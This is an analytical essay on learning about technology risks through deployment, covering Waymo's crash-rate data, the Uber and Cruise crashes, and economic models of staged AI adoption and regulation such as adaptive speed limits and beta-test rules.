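RAND assumed that self-driving cars would take 15 years to improve from 10 percent to about 90 percent safer than human drivers, but Waymo's driverless cars seem to have started near the top of that range. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles, through October 2023. That rate was 80 percent below the human benchmark, but it is based on only about three crashes.

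The reduction has barely changed since then. Waymo (2026) reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles, and the figure was the same after 220 million and 271 million. These figures are cumulative, so a recent improvement may not show in them. An earlier version of Waymo's data page, apparently from when the total was about 127 million miles, gives 0.74 injury crashes per million miles. Subtracting the earlier crashes and miles from the latest totals leaves a rate of about 0.61 for the driving since, which looks like an 18 percent improvement in roughly nine months.

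The human benchmark fell by about 9 percent between the same two periods, which suggests that Waymo had moved some of its driving to safer places. Relative to the benchmark, the reduction went from 81 to 83 percent, a change well within what chance would produce.

The yearly figures from Teoh and colleagues have the same problem. Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. It fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco, so a shift of driving between the two cities can't fully explain the decline. But there were only 16 crashes in 2023, and the human rate in San Francisco fell by a quarter in the same year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which uses California mileage from 2020 to 2024, also finds a small decline that could easily be due to chance.

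In June 2025, federal regulators stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions, so a national crash count that spans that date can fall even if no car drives better. Raw counts can also mislead in the other direction. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew there, while the rate per mile fell.

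To separate the effect of learning from the effects of changes in routes, speeds and software, researchers would have to compare successive versions on similar streets. Waymo pools data from all its versions because splitting them leaves too few crashes to analyze. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction in the injury rate, Waymo would have to drive about 530 million miles with each version. That would take more than five years at 50 million miles a quarter, and both versions would be obsolete by then. Engineers may well be able to tell that the software is improving from near misses and minor scrapes, which are more frequent, but outsiders cannot easily check that.

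Waymo may still have learned a lot from its deployment, since keeping the rate steady while entering new cities may require it. Teoh and colleagues read the record this way. But the evidence doesn't support a learning rate like RAND's. Most of the measurable gain over human drivers was present after 7 million driverless miles, so it must have come largely from simulation, supervised test driving and earlier engineering. Nobody has tried selling cars that are only 10 percent safer than human drivers and relying on public use to improve them.

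### Crashes that ended companies' programs

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber stopped its road tests, resumed them on a small scale that December, and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

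In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary with hundreds of the cars. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said Cruise had not told them about the dragging. Cruise then halted driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a collision. Cruise never resumed its robotaxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

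Both companies could withdraw their cars quickly because they owned them, though this did not undo the harm to the two victims. A manufacturer that had sold a million cars to the public would find withdrawal harder, so robotaxi deployment is easier to reverse than deployment of the privately owned cars that people had in mind in 2017.

Each crash helped end one company's program, but competitors kept going, so neither stopped the whole industry in the way Kalra feared. Based on the IIHS data, Waymo drove about 9 million driverless miles in 2023 and 40 million in 2024, the year after the Cruise collision. Nothing like the 20-year ban in the toy version of RAND's model has happened in the United States. Two cases are too few to show how likely such a ban is, especially since Waymo has so far avoided the kind of death that would test public patience most. Federal investigators are examining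 a recent collision in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, but the child's injuries were minor.

Politicians can also hold back robotaxis when no crash has prompted them to. In 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew her support for a bill that would have let Waymo operate in New York State outside New York City.

### Fixing a fault across a fleet

A legal recall of robotaxis can now be a software update that each car downloads. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how much such updates help.

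School districts in Austin and Atlanta found that Waymo's cars were illegally passing buses that had stopped to let children off. Federal regulators opened an investigation. Waymo changed its software and filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles, according to the technology trade group NetChoice, which cites the episode as a sign that the system works. But the problem continued, and Streetsblog NYC (2026) was still describing such violations in April.

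An update can reach every car quickly, but finding a correction that works takes many months. In this case, Waymo and the Austin district had to collect data together on buses' light patterns. Shared software also gives every car the same fault, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only that driver's car. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Streetsblog that a big software change may introduce new problems, so fast updates can spread faults as well as remove them.

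The dispute in Austin was a small version of the trade-off between harm from delay and harm from exposure. *The Waymo School Bus Problem* recounts that the district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours until it was sure of the fix. Waymo declined, pointing out that its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do. By Waymo's own figures, replacing a million robotaxi miles in Austin with human driving would lead to about 2.7 more injury crashes. The pause the district wanted, a few hours a day, would have led to a fraction of that number each week. The risk of continuing was that a car would hit a child getting off a bus, which an average over all driving does little to measure. Pausing only during those hours would have removed most of that risk and kept most of the benefit of robotaxi driving.

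### Companies that publish no mileage

Nearly everything known about driverless crash rates concerns Waymo. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat, and must report its crashes to federal regulators like other operators. But regulators do not require companies to report mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that Waymo shares its mileage voluntarily and other companies do not. Without comparable mileage, a list of Tesla's crashes can't show whether its robotaxis are safer than human drivers or than Waymo's. Rides with an employee on board would also need to be analyzed separately, since the employee may prevent some crashes.

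Because mileage data are missing, Jang compares the mix of crash types, but this cannot show how often any company's cars crash. Waymo's record also may not hold for other companies. In the IIHS sample, Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police, 38 of them in 2023, when Waymo had 16. The study lacks Cruise's mileage, so it cannot show whether Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile. The IIHS researchers want regulators to require every operator to report its miles by month and location, and Waymo supports stronger reporting rules.

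### Six years of diffusion

RAND was right about when the public could first ride in driverless cars, but its example has been far too optimistic about how quickly they would spread. In that example, driverless cars account for 80 percent of American miles after 40 years, which at a steady pace would mean 12 percent by 2026. Waymo now drives 200 million miles a year, about 0.006 percent of the 3.2 trillion that Americans drove in 2022. Adoption often starts slowly and then speeds up, so assuming a steady pace exaggerates the shortfall, but no ordinary adoption curve explains a gap this large.

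Waymo's mileage roughly quadrupled in 2024 and tripled in 2025. Even if it doubled every year from now on, it would take about 14 years to reach 80 percent of miles, and recent growth has been much slower than that. The company drove about 44 million miles in the last quarter of 2025, 50 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 51 million in the second, though ridership in California set a record in September.

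At this scale, cars that are 90 percent safer than human drivers would save about two lives a year. The estimate comes from RAND's method of multiplying annual road deaths (40,000) by the cars' share of miles (0.006 percent) and by the reduction in risk (90 percent).

So far, self-driving cars have roughly followed a path that Kalra and Groves thought implausible, becoming much safer before many people used them. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers while covering a tiny share of the country's miles, so a rule requiring them to be 75 percent safer might have delayed them very little. However, a regulator would have had trouble applying that rule in 2020, when Waymo drove only 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix. The record also comes from cities with little snow, mostly on streets other than freeways, so it doesn't show how much safer the cars would be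 on all the roads in RAND's scenario.

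## Two economic models of AI adoption that reach opposite answers

General-purpose AI may be harder to make safe before wide use than Waymo's cars were, because people use the same system for many purposes and some harms may come from uses nobody has tried yet. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu was one of them, according to *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024).

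Four months later, Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Todd Lensman released a model in which society should adopt a technology like AI slowly. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, answered with a model in which the need to learn about AI's harms is often a reason to adopt it sooner.

### Learning that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman divide the economy into many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. They call it a "disaster" if the new technology turns out to have seriously harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation or helping with cyberattacks. After a disaster, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage each year in proportion to the technology's quality, since an AI that writes better also writes better disinformation. Each sector would then be better off returning to the old technology, but some can't.

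Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives at a constant hazard rate λ. As long as nothing has happened, people become more confident that nothing will. Write μ for the probability they give to a future disaster, so that the odds are μ/(1 − μ). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, then gives

odds after t years = odds at the start × e^(−λt).

The amount of adoption does not appear in this rule, so society learns purely by waiting. A society that never used the technology would learn about its dangers exactly as fast as one that used it everywhere.

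A sector should switch when the extra output this year is worth more than the expected loss from being trapped with the new technology after a disaster. If the technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition is

Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (D − 1)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

Here Qₙ and Qₒ are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates. D is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Qₙ. The chance that a sector cannot switch back is η, so μλη is the chance per year that a disaster arrives and traps the sector. The bracket adds a trapped sector's two losses, the output it would have had from the old technology and the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing a yearly loss by ρ − g, where ρ is the discount rate, gives the present value of a loss that grows at rate g forever.

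### Forty to sixty years to full adoption

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. The new technology improves by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent a year, based on a McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to American growth. Both technologies start out equally good. Damage ranges from one to five times output, depending on the sector, and half of the sectors that use the new technology cannot switch back. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so λ is 0.05. Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of a disaster at 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms.

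The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster one. Their formula gives these shares along the way, provided no disaster has happened:

| Year | Probability that a disaster is still coming | Sectors using the technology if it grows 2.6 percent a year | If it grows 3.8 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 percent | 0 percent | under 1 percent |
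| 20 | 8 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| 30 | 5 percent | 29 percent | 14 percent |
| 40 | 3 percent | 78 percent | 30 percent |
| 50 | 2 percent | 100 percent | 58 percent |

Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they risk. Those that risk the least switch first, and others follow as the probability of a disaster falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Adoption also speeds up over time because the damage that society can accept in the next sector depends on 1/μ, which rises faster and faster as μ shrinks.

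With the slower technology, no sector switches until about year 18. By then the probability of a disaster has dropped from 20 to 9 percent, even though nobody has used the technology, because any coming disaster had a 60 percent chance of becoming apparent by that point, without doing damage. If people could discover the danger only by using the technology, they would have learned nothing about it in those 18 years.

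The slow start is also partly due to the assumption that both technologies begin equally good, which means early delay sacrifices almost no benefit. If the new technology were 20 percent better from the first day, then under the same formula the first sectors would switch in year 3 and the last in year 35.

The example gives little support for a pause as short as the one proposed in the open letter. At this learning rate, six months without bad news lowers the probability of a disaster from 20 to 19.6 percent. The letter's signatories also wanted to use the pause to write safety protocols, which the model leaves out.

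### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

The most surprising result is that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. For example, in one sector, a disaster would cause damage equal to twice the sector's output. In year 30, the sector's output with the new technology is scaled to 100, and the chance of being trapped by a disaster that year is about 0.13 percent.

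With the slower-growing technology, the old one would produce 84, so switching gains about 16 this year. A trapped sector would lose about 11,300 in present value. The expected loss is 0.13 percent of that, or 15, so the sector should switch. With the faster-growing technology, the old one would produce only 58, so the gain is 42. But the loss from being trapped rises to about 52,900, because the damage grows by 3.8 percent a year while people discount it by only 4 percent. The expected loss is then 70, so the sector should wait until about year 37.

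Acemoglu and Lensman add that a short delay matters less when the technology grows fast, since most of its benefits then lie far in the future. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

This result depends on the discount rate in their example. At 5 percent instead of 4, their formula gives full adoption in about year 32 with the faster technology and year 36 with the slower one, so faster growth now speeds up adoption. The model also doesn't work for growth above the discount rate, because total discounted output would then be infinite. That excludes the top of the McKinsey range, where the new technology would grow by 5.6 percent a year.

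The paradox also depends on the kind of damage. Faster growth leads to more adoption in sectors where damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) rerun the example in their *Online Appendix* with damage that stays fixed as the technology improves, and find that faster growth again leads to more adoption and that adoption is much faster overall. They think proportional damage is the more natural assumption for AI, since many feared misuses get worse as models become more capable. That seems right for disinformation and cyberattacks, but less obviously right for harms such as students' reliance on chatbots for homework.

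Gradual adoption also remains the best policy in the appendix's other tests, where sectors differ in how useful the technology is to them or in how easily they can switch back. Learning does not depend on use in any of these tests.

### Firms move too fast

The paths above are those a planner would choose when weighing the damage to everyone. A private firm counts only the damage that falls on itself, so it switches earlier. In a version of the example where each firm bears the square root of the social damage (2.2 times its output when the social damage is five times its output), firms complete the switch in about year 31 with slower growth and year 40 with faster growth, instead of years 43 and 59.

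A tax on using the technology could correct this if the government knew the damage in each sector. A single tax rate for all sectors works only if the sectors that do the most harm to society also do the most harm to themselves. That may not hold, since a social media company might profit from disinformation that damages a democracy. In that case, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date while leaving the others free to use it, an approach they say resembles the European Union's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI.

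### Learning that requires use

Gans keeps the main elements but changes where knowledge comes from. In the first of his model's two periods, society chooses the share x of the economy that adopts AI. Full adoption for one period brings a benefit b. With probability μ, AI is also harmful and does damage d, which is greater than b. Benefits and damage both scale with the share adopted. The model multiplies future amounts by a discount factor δ, which is slightly below one.

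If AI is harmful, society finds out by the end of the first period with probability x, the same rule as in the last shuttle example. After a first period without bad news,

new odds of harm = old odds × (1 − x).

Here the odds shrink by a factor that depends only on use, rather than only on time as in Acemoglu and Lensman's rule, so a pause (x = 0) leaves them unchanged.

Suppose b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9. If nobody could learn anything, society should adopt AI when b > μd, that is, when the probability of harm μ is below 0.20.

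Now suppose people can learn, and can stop using AI if it turns out to be harmful. Full adoption in the first period settles the question. Society continues only if AI is harmless, so the expected total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

With these numbers, trying AI everywhere has a positive expected value as long as μ is below 0.32. At a prior of 0.30, for example, the first period has an expected loss of 0.5 and the second has an expected gain of 0.7, or 0.63 after discounting, for a total of 0.13.

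Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints the limit as (1 + δ)b/(d − δb), which would equal 0.46. The minus sign should be a plus, because his own expression for the total gives (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). At a prior of 0.46, adopting AI would have an expected total of −0.81.

### When nobody can undo adoption

Gans then supposes that whoever adopts AI in the first period has to keep using it in the second. Full adoption would still reveal the truth, but too late to act on it. If society adopts a share x and then expands to everyone unless it gets bad news, the expected total is

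(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first part is what society would get from this plan if it learned nothing along the way. The second part is the value of learning, which is proportional to x(1 − x), the chance of discovering a harm times the share of the economy that can still avoid it. This value is zero if nobody adopts AI, because nobody learns anything, and also if everybody does, because nobody is left to protect. It is greatest when exactly half the economy adopts AI.

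The best share balances both parts:

x = ½ + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)].

With the same numbers, society should adopt AI fully if the probability of harm is below 0.12. At 0.15 it should adopt AI in 73 percent of the economy, and at 0.20 in 50 percent. The prospect of learning leads an optimist to adopt less than she otherwise would, and leads a pessimist who would otherwise have adopted nothing to try AI in a large part of the economy.

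The manuscript's upper limit on the prior for partial adoption works out to 0.27. Up to that limit, a first period without bad news would justify expanding to everyone, but the expected loss in the first period can still exceed the expected gain from expanding later. At a prior of 0.25, even the best partial launch has an expected total of −0.11, compared with zero for never adopting AI. Setting the total equal to zero puts the limit at about 0.23. Society would still adopt AI in 41 percent of the economy at that prior, but nowhere at a slightly higher one.

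The two-period model also greatly understates how much reversibility matters over a longer horizon. Suppose nine more periods like the second follow it, but all the learning still happens in the first. If society can abandon AI, it should then try full adoption at any prior up to 0.63, because the knowledge stays useful for longer. If it can't, full adoption is justified only at priors below 0.035, because a mistake lasts longer.

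### The same model with a laboratory

To compare his result with Acemoglu and Lensman's, Gans replaces learning from deployment with what he calls lab learning. If AI is harmful, a laboratory discovers this during the first period with a fixed probability, regardless of how much of the economy has adopted AI. The table below shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period, using a probability of one half and the same benefit, damage and discount factor as before.

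| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | all | all | all | all | all |
| 0.15 | all | all | 73 percent | all | wait |
| 0.22 | none | all | 44 percent | wait | wait |
| 0.30 | none | all | none | wait | wait |
| 0.40 | none | none | none | none | none |

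"Wait" means adopting nothing in the first period and everything in the second if the laboratory finds no harm.

At a prior of 0.30, with reversible adoption, the whole economy should start using AI at once if people learn from use, but wait for a period if they learn from laboratories. Changing this one assumption reproduces Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman within a single model.

The disagreement is narrower when adoption is irreversible. At a prior of 0.15, a society that expects to learn should hold back somewhat in either case. Gans's argument for speed is therefore strongest for systems that can be withdrawn. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay requires both that laboratory research works and that adoption is irreversible. If every sector in their model could switch back (η = 0), the right-hand side of their adoption condition would be zero, and each sector should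 adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one, however likely a disaster was.

The models also differ in when damage starts. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it starts when everyone learns about it, so a sector that can switch back suffers none. In Gans's model, AI can do damage for a whole period before anyone notices. Leaded gasoline, one of the examples in Gans's commentary, is closer to his assumption because it poisoned people before governments banned it. Adding unnoticed damage to Acemoglu and Lensman's model would give society a further reason to adopt slowly, as long as the model still assumed that society can learn without using AI.

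### Can a laboratory find the harms?

Gans accepts the logic of his opponents' model but rejects its premise. A pause makes sense only if people learn something during it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, describes misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as hard to assess without real deployment.

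Gans accepts that laboratory tests can be useful, and points out that regulators already test drugs, medical treatments and building materials before anyone can sell them. Such testing works when a product behaves in the world much as it did in the test, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short trial but change behavior once everyone uses it. Laboratory tests can also mislead in the other direction, keeping a useful system off the market because of early problems that people would have adapted to.

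Acemoglu and Lensman anticipated this objection. They call their learning assumption a simplification and defend it by saying that people can gradually recognize many misuses of a technology "without widespread adoption". That is plausible for a fair number of harms. Security researchers, for example, can test whether a model will write malicious code before it is widely used. But this defense supports only the weaker claim that a small amount of use reveals a lot, while the equations assume that people learn at full speed with no adoption at all.

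Acemoglu and Lensman concede the rest and leave it to future work. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that early adoption may increase the risks or help people learn about them, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. The published version separates learning about misuse in general from learning how to use the technology safely in a particular sector. Gans's model includes neither the increased risk nor the sector-specific learning, and adding either could change his answer. If early use of AI made a disaster more likely, for instance by showing criminals what it can do, the first period would do more harm than he assumes.

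Both sides use schools as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman worry that once students have language models, nobody will be able to take them away, even if the models clearly harm learning. Gans expects AI to make students harder to assess at first, and perhaps less motivated, but to give them new and more personal ways to learn over the longer term, which laboratory tests would not reveal. Both could be right, in which case schools belong in the table's column for irreversible adoption with learning from use. There, the best policy for a moderately worried planner is to let some schools adopt AI and keep others as they are.

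### Making early use less costly

Since so much depends on reversibility, Gans wants governments to work directly on making AI adoption easier to reverse. He suggests funding AI designs that differ from the dominant one, so that people have an alternative if the dominant design proves harmful. He cites nuclear power as a warning, because military priorities shaped the early choice of reactor designs and the industry then stayed with that choice.

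He also considers policies that reduce the damage, such as retraining for workers who lose their jobs or better defenses against cyberattacks. These policies partly substitute for learning. If adoption is reversible, the prior is 0.20, and the policies cut the damage d from 5 to 3, the value of what society learns from full adoption falls from 0.72 to 0.36, because there is less harm to avoid. But the expected net benefit in the first period rises from zero to 0.4, so early adoption as a whole becomes slightly more attractive.

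A single country can also let others go first. Gans notes that governments can learn from AI policies elsewhere, and that this usually leads to too little experimenting, since each would rather watch than take the risk. A small country therefore seems able to do much of its learning from deployment by waiting, but the world as a whole can't, because someone has to deploy first.

### How small can an experiment be?

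In his commentary for a general audience, Gans is more cautious than some readers of his paper might expect. He accepts that a pause may be advisable, and proposes many small-scale experiments to find harms early enough to limit them.

Small experiments are not worth running in his formal model because, like the trial on a tenth of the city's shuttle routes, they teach very little. When adoption is irreversible and the prior probability of harm is 0.22, the best choice is to let 44 percent of the economy adopt AI, which is worth about 0.06. A successful trial on 5 percent would lower the probability of harm only to 0.21, which is still too high to justify expanding adoption.

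Suppose instead that a trial in 5 percent of the economy has an even chance of revealing the harm. At the same prior of 0.22, running the trial and then adopting fully if nothing goes wrong is worth about 0.28, more than four times as much as the best launch under Gans's rule. This plan remains worthwhile up to a prior of 0.31, almost as high as the limit for fully reversible adoption.

This is also the case that fits Acemoglu and Lensman's defense of their own assumption. They and Gans disagree sharply if discovering a harm requires either no use or a great deal of it, but hardly at all if a little use is enough. The amount of use needed will differ from harm to harm. A few hundred testers may find that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but they can't find out how wages change when every firm has a chatbot.

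Neither model lets society choose between learning in a laboratory and learning from a trial, or combine them. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow both kinds of learning, and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study beta tests that a regulator can require before release. These two papers also drop the assumption of an all-knowing planner and examine what a regulator should do when developers have their own beliefs about the risk.

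## Speed limits and trial releases when developers know more than regulators

Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the harm. A developer with the same incentive usually also knows more about its system's flaws than a regulator does, so the regulator can't rely on it to say frankly how dangerous the system is. Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, look for a rule that protects society whatever the developer privately knows. Guerreiro and colleagues study the case where a developer sincerely believes its system is safer than the regulator thinks.

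### A grid of scale and time

Koh and Sanguanmoo place a technology on a grid of scale and time. Scale means how widely people use the technology or how far the company has developed it. In each period the company can raise the scale or hold it steady, but can't reduce it. The company never knows less at a larger scale or a later date, but it may learn different things by expanding quickly than by waiting.

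Suppose a company wants to sell an AI tutor to schools, and a tenth of them could try it first. Over a year, use in all schools is worth $100 million to society if the tutor is harmless. There is a 20 percent chance that it damages pupils' learning, in which case a year's use costs society $300 million. A trial in a tenth of schools has a tenth of the benefit or cost. Schools that adopt the tutor can't give it up, the example lasts three years, and there is no discounting. The damage becomes visible only in the second year, and only if some schools are using the tutor:

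| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schools | hidden | visible | visible |
| A tenth of schools | hidden | visible | visible |
| No schools | hidden | hidden | hidden |

Launching everywhere at once has an expected value of $20 million a year, or $60 million in total. Starting with a trial is worth $2 million in the first year. If the tutor is harmless, all schools then use it for two years, which adds $200 million. If it is harmful, the trial schools lose another $60 million. The expected total, in millions, is

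2 + 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 60 = 150.

Society should therefore start with the trial. But if the company receives all the benefits and bears only a fifth of the harm, it expects $204 million from launching everywhere and about $164 million from starting with the trial, so without regulation it launches everywhere.

### The adaptive speed limit

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and sets that path as the cap. The company pays no tax below the cap and may not go above it. This is an *adaptive speed limit*, because it restricts how much the company can grow in each period and changes as the regulator learns. For the tutor, the cap is a tenth of schools in year 1. In year 2 it rises to all schools if no damage has appeared and otherwise stays at a tenth.

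Their first theorem is that no other rule, including any tax or subsidy, gives society a better worst-case guarantee. The worst case covers anything the company might privately learn and any degree of bias toward expansion that the model allows. In the example, no rule can guarantee more than $150 million, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then the best possible result is what the regulator could achieve by choosing the path itself.

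The hard part of the proof is showing that private knowledge never makes the result worse than this. Since the company has more to gain from expanding than society does, any evidence bad enough to keep the company below the cap would also have persuaded society to hold back. A company that learns in advance that the tutor is harmful won't sell it even to the trial schools, where it would lose $6 million a year. If companies always found this out in time, the expected result would rise to $168 million. Weaker evidence might worry society, but the company would still expand to the cap, as it would have without that evidence.

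The second theorem is that, if the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with this guarantee. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where a different rule for the remaining periods would do at least as well in every case and better in some.

A rule that includes a subsidy can fail this test. Suppose the regulator paid the company $10 million a year to keep the tutor on the market. The worst case for society would be the same, since the model doesn't count payments as a social gain or loss. But a company that knew the tutor was harmful would now sell it anyway, so the regulator would do better to drop the subsidy. A tax below the cap, by contrast, could weaken the guarantee by deterring a company that had learned nothing bad.

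Both theorems still hold if waiting also gives people time to make a harmful technology safe, even if this becomes harder as the technology spreads.

The model's grid does not track how long people have been using a system. The company's knowledge depends only on the current scale and date, so a trial that began in year 2 would reveal the damage immediately, and starting late would be worth $148 million. If the damage takes a year of use to appear, a late trial would reveal it only in year 3 and be worth $76 million. The model therefore understates the cost of keeping a system out of use when side effects are slow to appear.

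The case for the cap also assumes that scale can't fall. If schools could drop the tutor after a bad first year, launching everywhere would be worth $180 million to society and starting with a trial $162 million, so the regulator would have no reason to impose the cap.

### An entry fee and a quota

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, had already studied a simpler case in which the developer learns only by developing the technology and the regulator learns nothing. The rule with the best worst-case outcome combines a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax, and a hard quota on development. The fee equals what the developer would expect to gain by developing up to the quota without learning anything.

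This version includes a fee because the regulator values the revenue. The regulator therefore sets the quota to maximize the combined payoff to society and the developer, which makes the quota at least as permissive as one based on society's payoff alone. In the 2026 model, the regulator does not value revenue, so the speed limit needs no fee.

A simple case shows why the quota has to be a hard limit. Suppose a developer gains 1 for each unit of scale if its technology is good and loses 1 if it is harmful, and harmful technology also costs society the square of the scale. A developer that is 51 percent confident its technology is good expects to gain 0.02 per unit, so it keeps expanding. At a scale of 10, its expected gain is 0.2, but society's additional expected loss is 49. A tax of 0.1 per unit would raise the confidence needed to expand to just over 55 percent, but a developer with that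 much confidence would still keep expanding.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, under many taxes that leave the developer more eager than the regulator to continue, the worst kind of learning is one in which bad news might arrive but hasn't yet. Each stage without bad news reassures the developer just enough to continue, though society would prefer it to stop. They consider this pattern natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. A quota limits the damage from false reassurance. If the regulator also learns as development proceeds, the best quota changes with the regulator's beliefs, as the later speed limit does.

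### Why liability falls short

Guerreiro and colleagues consider a developer that can sell an AI system to some or all households over two periods. The system harms other people in proportion to the number of users. The developer expects less harm than the regulator does and bears little of it.

Economists' usual remedy is to make the developer pay for the damage. In this model, that works perfectly if everyone agrees about the risk. But suppose a system would bring $10 million in benefits and might do $200 million in damage. A regulator who thinks the chance of damage is 10 percent expects $20 million in damage and would block the release. A developer who thinks the chance is 2 percent expects to pay $4 million and releases the system, even though it would be liable for all the damage.

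Limited liability makes the problem worse. If the developer can pay at most $50 million, its expected bill is only $5 million even if it agrees with the regulator about the risk.

The regulator could instead tax developers in advance for the harm it expects. But an optimistic developer also has a different view of what a trial is worth, so the right tax depends on how optimistic the developer is. The regulator can't observe this, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be worried. A single tax rate for all developers would be right only on average.

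The market may not correct the problem either. People will pay less for a system they know is bad for them, but not if they overlook the harm, such as damage to their memory or to their ability to work without the system.

### Beta testing and approval

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule gives the best result even when the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. The regulator permits full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and otherwise permits only a beta test, a trial with a limited number of users. After the test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

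The rule works because no developer in the model is more worried than the regulator. Each wants a test at least as large as the regulator does, so limiting the number of users produces exactly the test the regulator wants. That test is best according to the regulator's beliefs, but if the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer is right, the rule delays a good product. Guerreiro and colleagues also warn that large companies may influence regulators and that high compliance costs could hold back innovation.

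The right size for a test depends on how quickly it yields information. In the model, the chance of learning about the harms is

(users in the test / users needed for certainty)^α,

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose certainty would require the whole population and α is one half. A test on 1 percent of people then has a 10 percent chance of success, compared with 1 percent under the rule in Gans's model of AI adoption.

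Suppose also that each test user adds $10 of expected net harm, and that the knowledge would be worth $5 per person in the population. The best test covers about 6 percent of people and has a 25 percent chance of success. A developer who thought the knowledge was worth twice as much relative to the harm would want to test on 25 percent. If testing on 1 percent of people were enough to guarantee success, the best test and the developer's preferred test would both cover 1 percent. But if the chance of success were proportional to the size of the test, as Gans assumes, no test would be worth running.

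If release is irreversible, the regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' model skips the beta test and allows or forbids the system based on what it already believes. The paper derives this by giving the second period no weight, which also removes any benefit from using the test's results later. This assumption is stricter than the irreversibility in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, where a company can't reduce its scale but can stop increasing it. With that weaker form of irreversibility, a trial can still protect everyone outside it, as in the tutor example.

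Regulators already use similar trials, often called *regulatory sandboxes*. Britain's financial regulator introduced one in 2015, more than 50 others have followed, and the EU's AI Act also provides for them. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that companies would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. They now cite Anthropic, which released its Claude Mythos model only to selected partners in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. Companies can therefore run such trials voluntarily, but they may not choose the size society needs.

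### Measuring scale and enforcing a cap

Anthropic's next release, on June 9, 2026, tested several of these assumptions. It included two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

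A regulator that caps scale must decide how to measure it. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the computing power used in training or the extent of roll-out. A limit on computing power would have treated the two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, alike. A limit on the number of users would have restricted Fable 5 more, although Mythos 5 gave its users more dangerous abilities. A useful measure would probably have to combine what a system can do, who can use it and how well its safeguards work.

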